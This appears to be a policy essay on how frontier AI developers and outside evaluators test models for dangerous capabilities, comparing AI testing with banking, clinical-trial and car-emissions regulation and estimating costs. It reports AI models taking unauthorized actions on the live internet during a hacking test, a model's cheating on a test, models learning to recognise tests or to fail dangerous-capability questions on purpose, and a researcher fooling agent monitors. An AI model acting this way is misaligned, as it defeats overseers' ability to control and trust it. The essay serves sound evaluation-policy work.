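STREAM is a voluntary standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests. A group of researchers published it in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. For each test, a report should cover:

- how the test relates to a particular threat;
- how its makers built it and how they grade the answers;
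- which version of the model they tested and how they elicited its abilities;
- how the model performed, including the uncertainty in its score;
- what baseline they compared it with;
- how they interpreted the result, including what result would have changed their conclusion.

A developer could follow all of this and still choose an easy test. But readers would see that the test was easy, and they could tell whether a score changed because of a new model or a new method.

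Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 would do fairly well on some of these points and poorly on others. It states the pass mark for each of its five automated biology tests. It is weakest on elicitation, because it gives both the number of attempts and the limits on time and tokens for only two of the five. For the virology questions it mentions an average over several trials, and for the other two tests it gives neither attempts nor limits. STREAM started with chemistry and biology, so it doesn't cover hacking tests.

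### When does Anthropic need an outside reviewer?

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report meets two conditions: it covers a model the company has concluded is over its threshold for automated AI research, and its public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the CEO, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets the second condition, and the Trust can also request a review in other cases.

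The first condition is badly placed because it makes outside review optional when a company has just decided that a model falls slightly short of a threshold, which is when an outside opinion is most valuable. A close call on novel weapons never triggers the requirement. Anthropic has done more than its policy requires. METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research even though Anthropic had not concluded that its models were over the threshold.

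The review rule refers to a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic didn't identify one in its November determination, which makes the rule harder to apply. Anthropic could therefore argue that its next Risk Report, due by February 2027, doesn't need a full review. That argument would be hard to reconcile with another passage, where the company promises outside review of its reports on security and monitoring once it reaches this threshold.

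Reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead, and their revenue and reputation must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved can't have close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the Trust's approval. The reviewers receive a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the information, the reasoning, the redactions and any disagreements. Under the policy, Anthropic doesn't ask them to run or repeat a test.

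About once a year, another third party reviews Anthropic's compliance with the policy's main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". This reviewer could confirm that a report came out on time but would have little basis to object to weak elicitation.

### Checking the reasoning or running the tests

Most of METR's published reviews of Anthropic check the company's reasoning. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned the February Risk Report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR reviewed an unredacted report about Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but could have used more analysis in places.

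An outside reviewer can catch a bad inference, as METR did when Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Weak elicitation is harder to detect from a written report. Anthropic's August report also includes a review by Claude of the assessment of misaligned models, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so that review is not independent.

Running tests can reveal things that reading a report wouldn't. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, according to the report, so METR concluded that current models would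 find it very hard to do the same. Even a direct test needed interpretation before it supported a conclusion about risk.

An outside tester also has discretion over the method, but makes the choices in place of the company. METR, for example, had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. If the same organization tests several companies' models, readers at least get results based on one set of choices. METR has started to work this way on another risk. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a single pilot that examined the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

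A thorough assessment takes a lot of work. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks and covered one threshold. Anthropic has four thresholds and publishes two to four Risk Reports a year. Assessing every threshold as thoroughly for every report would take roughly five to nine people working full-time all year.

### What METR can see and publish

METR's terms with Anthropic changed during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but did not change its conclusions. A veto can still influence a reviewer who knows about it, and readers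 can't measure that effect.

The November reviews had narrower restrictions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on what was missing. In the longer assessment of AI research, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers could tell roughly what was missing, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

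In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that the team had six people. The team received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

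This access still depends on the company's goodwill. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the point. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without the company's consent.

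METR has taken some care over its independence. It accepted free tokens from Anthropic for the assessment but no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Donations fund METR, which also provides technical help to the European AI Office and partners with the UK's AI Security Institute. This mix of donors and partners makes METR less dependent on any one company, but companies and regulators may also miss the same problems METR does.

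Outside review can also come too late to affect a release. On November 5, METR published its doubts about Anthropic's July 15 models, 113 days after that date. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A team inside the company could shorten this delay, provided it sees the evidence before the determination.

### Tests by government institutes

The UK's AISI runs its own tests. In one hacking evaluation, it gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while the model's cyber safeguards were off, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. Three other incidents had happened because a third party's test environment mistakenly allowed internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems with the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions in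 pursuit of a narrow task.

AISI's choice of a more realistic environment affected what it learned, because a test on a closed network might have missed how the model behaved toward real systems and people. The choice also exposed outsiders to the model. Government testers face the same trade-offs as companies. AISI has no legal power to make a developer adopt its methods or accept its results, so companies can choose whether to follow its example in using large token budgets, for instance.

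The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which grew out of an institute that began testing companies' models under voluntary agreements in 2024. OpenAI has proposed making a stronger CAISI the government's main body for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the obligations listed in OpenAI's wider plan must be met in order and have prerequisites the plan doesn't state. The list includes comparable transparency reports, which are difficult to produce. For example, nobody can yet properly compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's ExploitBench scores.

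### Which choices does each instrument close?

| Instrument | Tests and baselines | Elicitation | Pass marks | Weighing the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European code | Open, within a standard of quality | Partly closed: must match realistic attackers | Open, but tiers must be measurable | The company, subject to the Commission's powers |
| California and New York laws | Open | Open | Open | The company |
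| STREAM | Open, but reported | Open, but reported | Open, but reported | Open, but explained |
| Anthropic's external review | Open | Open | Open | The company, with public criticism |
| Tests by METR, SecureBio or AISI | The tester chooses | The tester chooses | The tester can set its own, which don't bind the company | The company |
| Evaluation by the European Commission | The Commission or its experts choose | The Commission or its experts choose | The Commission decides what complies | The Commission, subject to the courts |

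Only a Commission evaluation takes the final judgment away from the company.

### Proposals for new laws

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that he wanted the US to require testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research. A law that did only this would have the same gap as the companies' frameworks, because it would name the risks but leave developers to decide how to test for them.

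*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November with an early outline for legislation. Three of its five principles directly concern testing: requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The principle on embedded evaluators would extend to other developers roughly what Anthropic has begun with METR. The effect of such a law would depend on whether evaluators could choose their own tests and whether a company could release a model over their objections. Anthropic's policy suggests a strong version, in which third parties would ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate.

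In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but companies don't make standardized claims about AI risk, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards.

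This objection is strongest for loss of control. It is weaker for hacking, where an auditor could already check the number of attempts, the token limit and the rule for counting a success. Legislators could require developers to disclose these details long before anyone agrees on the best test.

Amodei's fourth principle, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, would depend even more on method. If a law set the limit at twice the earlier rate of progress, Anthropic could be anywhere from well within the limit to far over it, based on METR's range of estimates. Legislators would therefore have to choose the measure along with the limit.

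## What have other fields learned from open and fixed test methods?

When banks could use their own methods to measure risk, they got very different results for the same loans and tended to report less risk when that saved them money. Fixed methods have a mixed record. After researchers had to name the main outcome of large heart trials in a public register, the share with positive results fell from 57 to 8 percent, though other causes may have contributed. Europe's fixed laboratory test for car emissions became less accurate over the years, probably in large part because carmakers learned how to do well on it.

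### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under Basel II, an international standard from 2004, a bank could estimate the risk of its loans with its own models if its supervisor approved them. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. An AI developer is in a similar position when its own tests determine which safeguards it has to put in place.

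*Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes an experiment by the Basel Committee, which writes these standards. Seventeen banks calculated the capital they would need for identical hypothetical trading portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation was 24 to 30 percent of the mean. At that spread, a bank somewhat above the average might set aside €127 million for a portfolio that a bank somewhat below it would cover with €73 million. When the Committee recalculated one risk measure with three of the banks' choices fixed, including how far back their data went, the spread fell by only about a third. The remaining spread came from differences in how the banks had worked out each portfolio's past gains and losses.

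The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports a similar disagreement over ordinary loans. The 32 banks it studied largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10 percent, an unusual model could move the ratio by as much as two points in either direction. This is a problem for any rule with a threshold. Two AI companies could likewise agree on which of two models is more dangerous but disagree on whether either is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

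These experiments show a spread but not a bias. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, looked for bias in data from Germany, where banks moved to the new rules one group of loans at a time. Two banks could therefore lend to the same firm in the same year under different rules. Both estimated the firm's chance of default, but only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower, enough to reduce the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The gap was widest where banks gained most from a low estimate. The banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

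However, when an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimate didn't change significantly. The incentive therefore probably affected how well the banks' models measured risk, especially for new loans, rather than leading the banks to simply lower their estimates. AI testers can bias an assessment in much the same way, without altering a score, if they look for faults mainly in alarming results.

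Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a related pattern in the United States, where several banks often share one large loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risk on the same loans, and the difference could change a typical loan's risk-weighted value, which determines the capital it requires, by 33 percent. The pattern probably doesn't just reflect greater optimism at these banks, because it remained after the researchers allowed for each bank's lasting characteristics, and the low estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates the banks charged.

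Regulators responded by limiting how much a bank could gain from using its own models. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 percent of the figure given by the regulators' standard method. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's models give 60, the bank has to use 72.5. The Committee also banned internal models for some assets, partly because defaults on certain loans are too rare to model reliably.

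Regulators still disagree about this floor. The UK plans to apply the standard from January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). *US blows the floors off Basel III* reports that US regulators, who had fought for the floor, abandoned it in 2026. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out that the US proposal also removes most internal models for credit and operational risk, so it is hardly a return to open methods. Alexander's *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (December 1, 2026) reported a French official's view that reviews and repairs of banks' models had already dealt with the variation.

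AI regulators would find it hard to copy the floor because it needs a standard method to compare with, and nobody has written one for most dangerous AI capabilities. They also have much less evidence for checking developers' estimates. Behn and his colleagues compared the banks' estimates with actual defaults and calculated that using the real default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. AI has caused no comparable series of catastrophes, so nobody can calculate how far off developers' estimates are.

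The Basel Committee didn't want all banks to use the same model, since this could make the financial system less stable. A shared AI test would carry a similar risk, because if the test missed a danger, every company using it would miss that danger too.

### Can results differ this much without bad faith?

People who, unlike the banks, have no money at stake can also reach very different results. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for players with dark skin) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31.

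Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Two teams picked at random would have agreed on whether the effect was significant only 56 percent of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because two nearly equal estimates can fall on opposite sides of the line for significance, just as two close scores can fall on opposite sides of a pass mark.

Much of the analysts' work was deciding which other influences on red cards to allow for, and the 29 analyses used 21 different combinations. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor other analysts' ratings of their work explained why the results differed, so a reader couldn't have found the right answer by trusting the best-rated team. Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that such differences may be hard to avoid even among honest experts. Different results from two AI companies are therefore, on their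 own, poor evidence that either company chose its method in bad faith.

METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied by a similar amount, from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and also came from one set of data. AI developers usually have even more freedom than the football analysts, since they choose which data to collect as well as how to analyze them. But the football question was unusually open to interpretation, because it concerned a modest effect in match records that many other factors influenced. When a model writes a working exploit in 98 percent of trials, analysts have much less room to disagree about whether it can do that task.

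### Naming the outcome before publishing the results

A clinical trial often measures many things, and a useless drug can look helpful on one of them by chance. If such a drug has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a significant benefit on any one measure, it has about a 40 percent chance of showing one on at least one of 20 independent measures (1 − 0.975²⁰). Researchers who choose their main measure after seeing the data can then report a success. To prevent this, registration requires them to name the main measure in a public database. The largest such database, ClinicalTrials.gov, was created under a 1997 US law.

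*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

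Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the main one, they could have reported success in nearly half of the trials, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin looked at several other explanations:

- **Stronger competition.** New drugs look less impressive if researchers compare them with effective drugs instead of placebos. But the share of trials that used a placebo barely changed, from 60 to 64 percent.
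- **Fewer good drugs.** Approvals of new heart drugs fell from about 1998. Nearly all of these trials, however, tested treatments that researchers had already studied.
- **Better ordinary care.** If patients already do well, a new treatment has less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain part of the change.
- **More involvement by the institute.** It took a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, while outside researchers had started most of the earlier ones.

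A change in what the trials measured can't explain the drop. The later trials also more often counted deaths, heart attacks and strokes instead of measures such as blood pressure, but among the trials in the paper's tables that counted such events, about half of the earlier ones were positive, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

The timing is a bigger weakness. Twelve of the later trials received their first funding in 1996 or earlier, before the register existed, so registration could have affected what their researchers reported but not how they first designed the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish the cause. It's reasonable to think registration accounts for a good part of the drop, but nobody knows how much.

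Outside this group of trials, many researchers didn't register their trials at all. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a systematic review, combined the results of 19 studies and estimated that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25 percent in 2005 to 52 percent in 2015.

AI testers can also choose a measure after seeing the results. Mythos 5.1's result on ExploitBench could be 54, 74 or 79 percent, depending on the measure. A company that named its measure beforehand couldn't pick among them afterwards, but it could still report the other two, as the heart researchers did with their secondary findings.

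However, drug researchers and AI developers can have different incentives. Researchers who test a drug usually hope to find an effect, so they have reason to make the trial sensitive enough to detect one. An AI developer that hopes to find no danger could register a weak test, such as one with too low a token limit, run it exactly as planned and get the low score it wanted.

AI models also change faster than drugs. One of the heart trials took 14 years from first funding to publication, and aspirin stayed the same throughout. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, so a plan that suits one model may already be out of date for the next.

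### Cars that did well in the laboratory

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. For a long time the official figures came from a single laboratory test, in which every car went through the same driving cycle. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, report that cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4 percent more on the road than in the test, and that the gap had grown to about 37 percent by 2016. *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), an earlier study from the same research organization, the ICCT, used a different mix of data and put the gap at 8 percent in 2001 and 39 percent in 2017.

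An unrealistic test alone would produce a fairly steady gap. This gap grew so much while the test stayed the same that carmakers probably got better at the test faster than they improved their cars, although changes in equipment and driving habits may also have contributed. Volkswagen went as far as fraud. In 2015, US regulators revealed that its diesel cars had software that recognized official tests and reduced nitrogen oxide emissions during them.

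The EU began to introduce a more realistic laboratory test in 2017. It also added a road test for nitrogen oxides, and since 2021 new cars have had to carry meters that record how much fuel they use. According to the meters, cars with combustion engines registered in 2021 emitted 18 percent more carbon dioxide than their official figures, and those registered in 2023 emitted 19 percent more. Owners' fuel records, the main source for the older estimates, show a gap of only 11 to 12 percent. By either measure the new test is much more accurate than the old one, but the gap is slowly growing again.

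In 2023, plug-in hybrids emitted about five times as much on the road as their official value under the new test, mainly because people drive on electricity much less than the test assumes. AI testers also have to guess how people will use a model. If they set a token limit far below what attackers would use, they can follow a fixed procedure perfectly and still get a badly misleading score.

Official average emissions of new cars fell by 28 percent between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15 percent. Excluding electric cars, the real reduction was only 1 percent. The European Commission must now examine whether it could use the meter data to adjust each manufacturer's official results from 2030. That would keep the laboratory test but give manufacturers less reason to design cars around it.

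The meters work because every car emits something on every trip, so errors in the test show up in millions of small measurements. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might have a billion harmless conversations before a dangerous one, and the harmless ones would reveal little about it. Hacking is somewhat more like car emissions, because attacks are more common and developers can look for them in their usage records.

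Test recognition is also a harder problem in AI. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognize emissions tests, and investigators could find it in the code. A model can learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, and researchers can't yet reliably tell from its weights whether it has.

The old car test was used for more than 15 years while the gap grew. The meters are quicker, but in June 2026 the latest data covered only cars registered up to 2023. An AI developer that waited that long for a similar check of its tests would learn how accurate they had been for models it had long since replaced.

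## What would it cost to fix the methods in advance?

Setting the rules of testing in advance would cost a leading AI developer a few million dollars a year. These rules cover how many attempts a model gets, what score counts as a warning and how testers analyze the results. Setting the test tasks in advance as well would cost more, and the tasks wouldn't last as long as the rules, because many become too easy for new models within months. Small developers and most academic groups couldn't afford the full program.

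### Why leave the methods open?

Anthropic presents the openness of its policy as temporary. It hopes to make its recommendations "increasingly specific over time" as it learns more about AI capabilities and threats, though it accepts that companies' standards may differ in the meantime.

A large experiment in the summer of 2025 shows how hard it is to choose a pass mark in advance. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modeled on building a virus from its genetic sequence (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Half could use AI models and the web, and the other half could use only the web. The researchers assumed that 40 percent of the AI group and 19 percent of the web group would complete the three core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 27 and 12 percent. The actual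 figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent, so a pass mark based on either set of estimates would have been far off.

Williams and Freund likewise argue that the industry shouldn't settle on one approach too early. But they also think Anthropic could have made more promises about procedure without giving up much, such as requiring the board's approval before it releases models above a certain level of capability.

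Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, want much firmer commitments. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, they compare AI developers with mature industries. Oil companies record each known risk with either a plan to reduce it or a manager's signature accepting it, and they study accidents and near misses to find risks they had overlooked. Nuclear plants have enough backup systems to survive several unprecedented failures. NASA often publishes its estimate of the chance of catastrophe and the level at which it would consider stopping. None of the five AI frameworks they reviewed, dated 2023 to March 2025, explained how the company would assign probabilities.

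This comparison supports fixing the decision rule more than fixing the tests. A company could state how much risk it accepts and still change its tests every month. A fixed list of tests might worsen the problem Collman and colleagues emphasize most, which is that a company has probably missed something important.

### Prices for trials, baselines and computing

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. In an essay for METR (2026), one of the organizers writes that the trial took a team of four more than a year and that skilled staff were harder to find than money. The organizer estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. Testers can rerun a question set on every new model, whereas each trial needs new participants.

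Companies could share a trial, since most of its costs are fixed. But participants in this trial could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so it couldn't show whose model helped most. A separate group of 75 people for each additional company would cost up to $930,000 at the trial's average cost per person, though probably less.

Studies done on a computer are easier to organize. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people without a scientific background worked on written tasks over two months, and 47 people with a scientific background and programming experience worked on longer tasks. The most complex tasks took up to 13 hours, according to Scale AI. A study like this can't show whether someone has hands-on lab skills, such as keeping cells alive.

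Surveys are cheaper still, and fixing their wording in advance costs almost nothing. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their work and paid about 70 percent of them an average of $200 each, for a total of roughly $49,000.

Human baselines for software tasks cost more because the testers have to hire professionals. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, estimates that baselines for METR's main set of tasks cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. Creating the tasks cost even more. Baselines become more expensive as models improve, because longer tasks need more specialized people, who also fail more often.

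Computing costs depend on the model and on how often testers repeat each task. Bowley reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that an attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 on one of AISI's simulated networks used 100 million tokens, cost about $80 and took around 10 hours. Claude Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so a similar attempt would cost about $400.

Tests of research ability can be more expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one run of PaperBench, in which a model has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, at about $9,500, so eight runs would cost about $76,000. Repeating a test can change the result a great deal. Performance on one customer-service test fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when the model had to succeed consistently over eight runs.

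For staff, IFP, a US think tank, estimates about $350,000 a year per technical employee, including overhead.

### A sample budget

The budget below is for a developer that releases six major models a year and tests how much they can help with biology, hacking and AI research. It uses the prices above, with $300,000 for human baselines because tasks have become longer.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
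|---|---|---|
| Laboratory uplift trials | 2 trials at $1.9 million | $3.8 million |
| Hacking tests | 6 models, 100 tasks, 10 attempts per task at $400 | $2.4 million |
| AI research test | 6 models, 8 runs of PaperBench at $9,500 | $0.46 million |
| Human baselines | 1 new set | $0.3 million |
| New tests | 1 at $2.9 million and 2 at $0.4 million | $3.7 million |
| Staff | 10 people at $350,000 | $3.5 million |
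| Total | | About $14.2 million |

Most of this money pays for thorough testing, which a company needs whether or not it fixes the method. Fixing the method adds about $3.3 million. That covers nine extra attempts at each hacking task ($2.16 million), seven extra runs of the research test per model ($0.4 million), and two of the ten employees ($0.7 million). A company that already repeats its tests would pay less.

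These figures are rough. Developers pay less than the list price to run their own models, although they could use the chips for other work. The staff figure assumes US government salaries, and a leading AI company probably pays much more. Doubling the staff figure would bring the total to $17.7 million.

The price of a long hacking attempt is the most uncertain number. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, calculates a ceiling of $12,500 for 100 million tokens with Mythos Preview, assuming that every token is charged at the output price. At that price, the hacking tests alone would cost $75 million a year. The $400 figure is more realistic because it scales up an actual bill, but that bill was for an attempt that completed only 22 of the network's 32 steps.

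A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the main duties in the California and New York laws, would spend 2.8 percent of that revenue on this program, while a startup with $20 million would spend 71 percent. CAISI, the US government's testing center, has about $15 million a year, so testing a single developer this thoroughly would use nearly its whole budget. IFP thinks the center needs $84 million for all its duties, including $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to monitor AI and run the tests.

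Academic researchers have even smaller budgets. According to a Hugging Face article, one run of GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, can cost $2,829, more than some graduate students' annual travel budgets. Companies, universities and auditors often pay to run the same test on the same model, so sharing results would save money. If each expensive run served two groups instead of one, the field would save more than it could by shortening the tests, according to the article.

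### Costs that don't appear in the budget

There is strong evidence that tests become outdated. METR reports that models beat most benchmarks within months, but IFP expects that the government could use its evaluations for many years before they need major updates. Both can be right, because a test that the strongest models beat can't rule out danger in them but still works for weaker models. METR's estimate is more relevant to a leading developer. If a $0.4 million test stays useful for six months, replacing it that often costs $0.8 million a year.

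Trials also become outdated as new models come out. Companies released four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks.

There is less evidence that developers would train their models to do well on a known test. *How to game the METR plot* argues that they could do so by training on machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks similar to METR's, but this isn't evidence that any developer has. Only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's time horizon.

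A company could train a model to fail or refuse the known questions in a test for dangerous abilities while leaving related abilities intact. One protection is a holdout set, tasks that testers withhold to check whether a model has only learned the published ones. Hugging Face cites a review of 17 benchmarks for AI agents, 12 of which had no adequate holdout set.

Publishing test content may also help attackers. Before publishing their trial, Hong and colleagues had a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security consider the risks. Scale AI acknowledges that someone could misuse its study's findings, and it kept the study entirely digital to limit the harm. Neither account describes any actual misuse. The danger comes mainly from detailed questions and answers, since knowing that every model gets ten attempts wouldn't help an attacker make a weapon.

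Passing a fixed test can create false assurance. If a company had promised to treat its models as safe unless the laboratory trial found a statistically significant benefit on the main outcome, the models would have passed. But so few participants finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other results suggested that the models helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the company had instead promised to add safeguards unless the trial ruled out a doubling, it would have had to add them.

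Slow tests can seriously delay a release. According to METR, companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run and check its own set of software tests. A developer that made six releases a year and ran an eight-week trial before each, one after another, would spend 48 weeks of the year waiting.

The METR essay therefore proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, with quick tests before each release. If a trial gave a worrying result, the company could strengthen the safeguards on models it had already released. This approach wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't take them back. It also wouldn't work if a few months of extra risk were intolerable.

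The cost of a delay to a company is much less clear. Customers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the company loses only the additional sales from the new one and any customers who leave for a competitor. Those losses could still be far larger than the testing budget.

Exemptions could remove most of the burden on small developers. Anthropic wants regulators to spare smaller companies unnecessary work and suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers let models trained with little computing power skip the full assessment, unless the models have specialized abilities.

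Exemptions based on company size may not stay safe for long. Cottier (2025) says in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough testing costs millions of dollars a year, while the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 9 to 900. A small company might therefore soon build a model with abilities that once required thorough testing at a large one. An exemption would have to depend on the model's abilities as well as the company's size.

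### Six partial measures

A company doesn't have to fix everything at once. The table compares six measures, with costs from the sample budget. It divides the two additional employees' time among four of the measures. One employee works on the repeated tests, and the other spends half their time on the extra analysis and a quarter each on the test plan and the log.

| Measure | Extra cost per year | Choice it closes | Room for better tests |
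|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum elicitation effort | $2.2 million | Lowest number of attempts and size of budget | Yes, the minimum can apply to any test |
| Test plan filed before results | $90,000 | Pass marks, baselines and main analysis for one assessment | Yes, each model can have a new plan |
| Fixed tests repeated on every model | $750,000 | Which tests count in comparisons over time | Only if new tests run alongside |
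| Log of departures from plan | $90,000 | None, but it reveals changes | Yes |
| Secret tests held by a third party | $0.4–2.9 million to build each test, plus running costs | The company's choice of those tests | Yes, the third party can replace them |
| Results across reasonable analyses | $175,000 | Publishing only the most favorable analysis | Yes |

A rule could set a minimum elicitation effort, such as ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each on long hacking tasks. This would probably bring out more ability than common practice does, since AISI and Irregular found that recent models make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Companies could object that any number will soon be out of date and that staff will stop as soon as they reach the minimum.

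Stating the minimum in dollars would help with the first objection. Crosley quotes AISI's prices for a run of 100 million tokens, which range from about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 to $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A minimum of $85 would buy about 7 billion tokens with the DeepSeek model. The required number of tokens would grow as tokens became cheaper, just as an attacker's options would. To discourage staff from stopping at the minimum, the rule could require scores at several budgets, so readers could see whether the model was still improving. AISI already tests this way and is working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, which would reduce the cost.

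A test plan filed in advance can still allow for repairs, as the laboratory trial shows. This addresses the Frontier Model Forum's objection that testers often find flaws only once they have started. On the trial's second day, Hong and colleagues added an easier standard for measuring liquids because few participants were accurate enough to move on to the next tasks. After the trial, they cut the amount of virus required for success to one-fifth of the original because they had given participants too little material. The analysts still didn't know who had used AI, so they couldn't choose this change to favor either group. The paper discloses both amendments.

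A company testing its own model can't fully copy this protection, because everyone knows that a higher pass mark makes release easier. It could ask an outsider to approve any change to the mark. If the plan contained sensitive details, the company could file it with a reviewer and publish most of it later.

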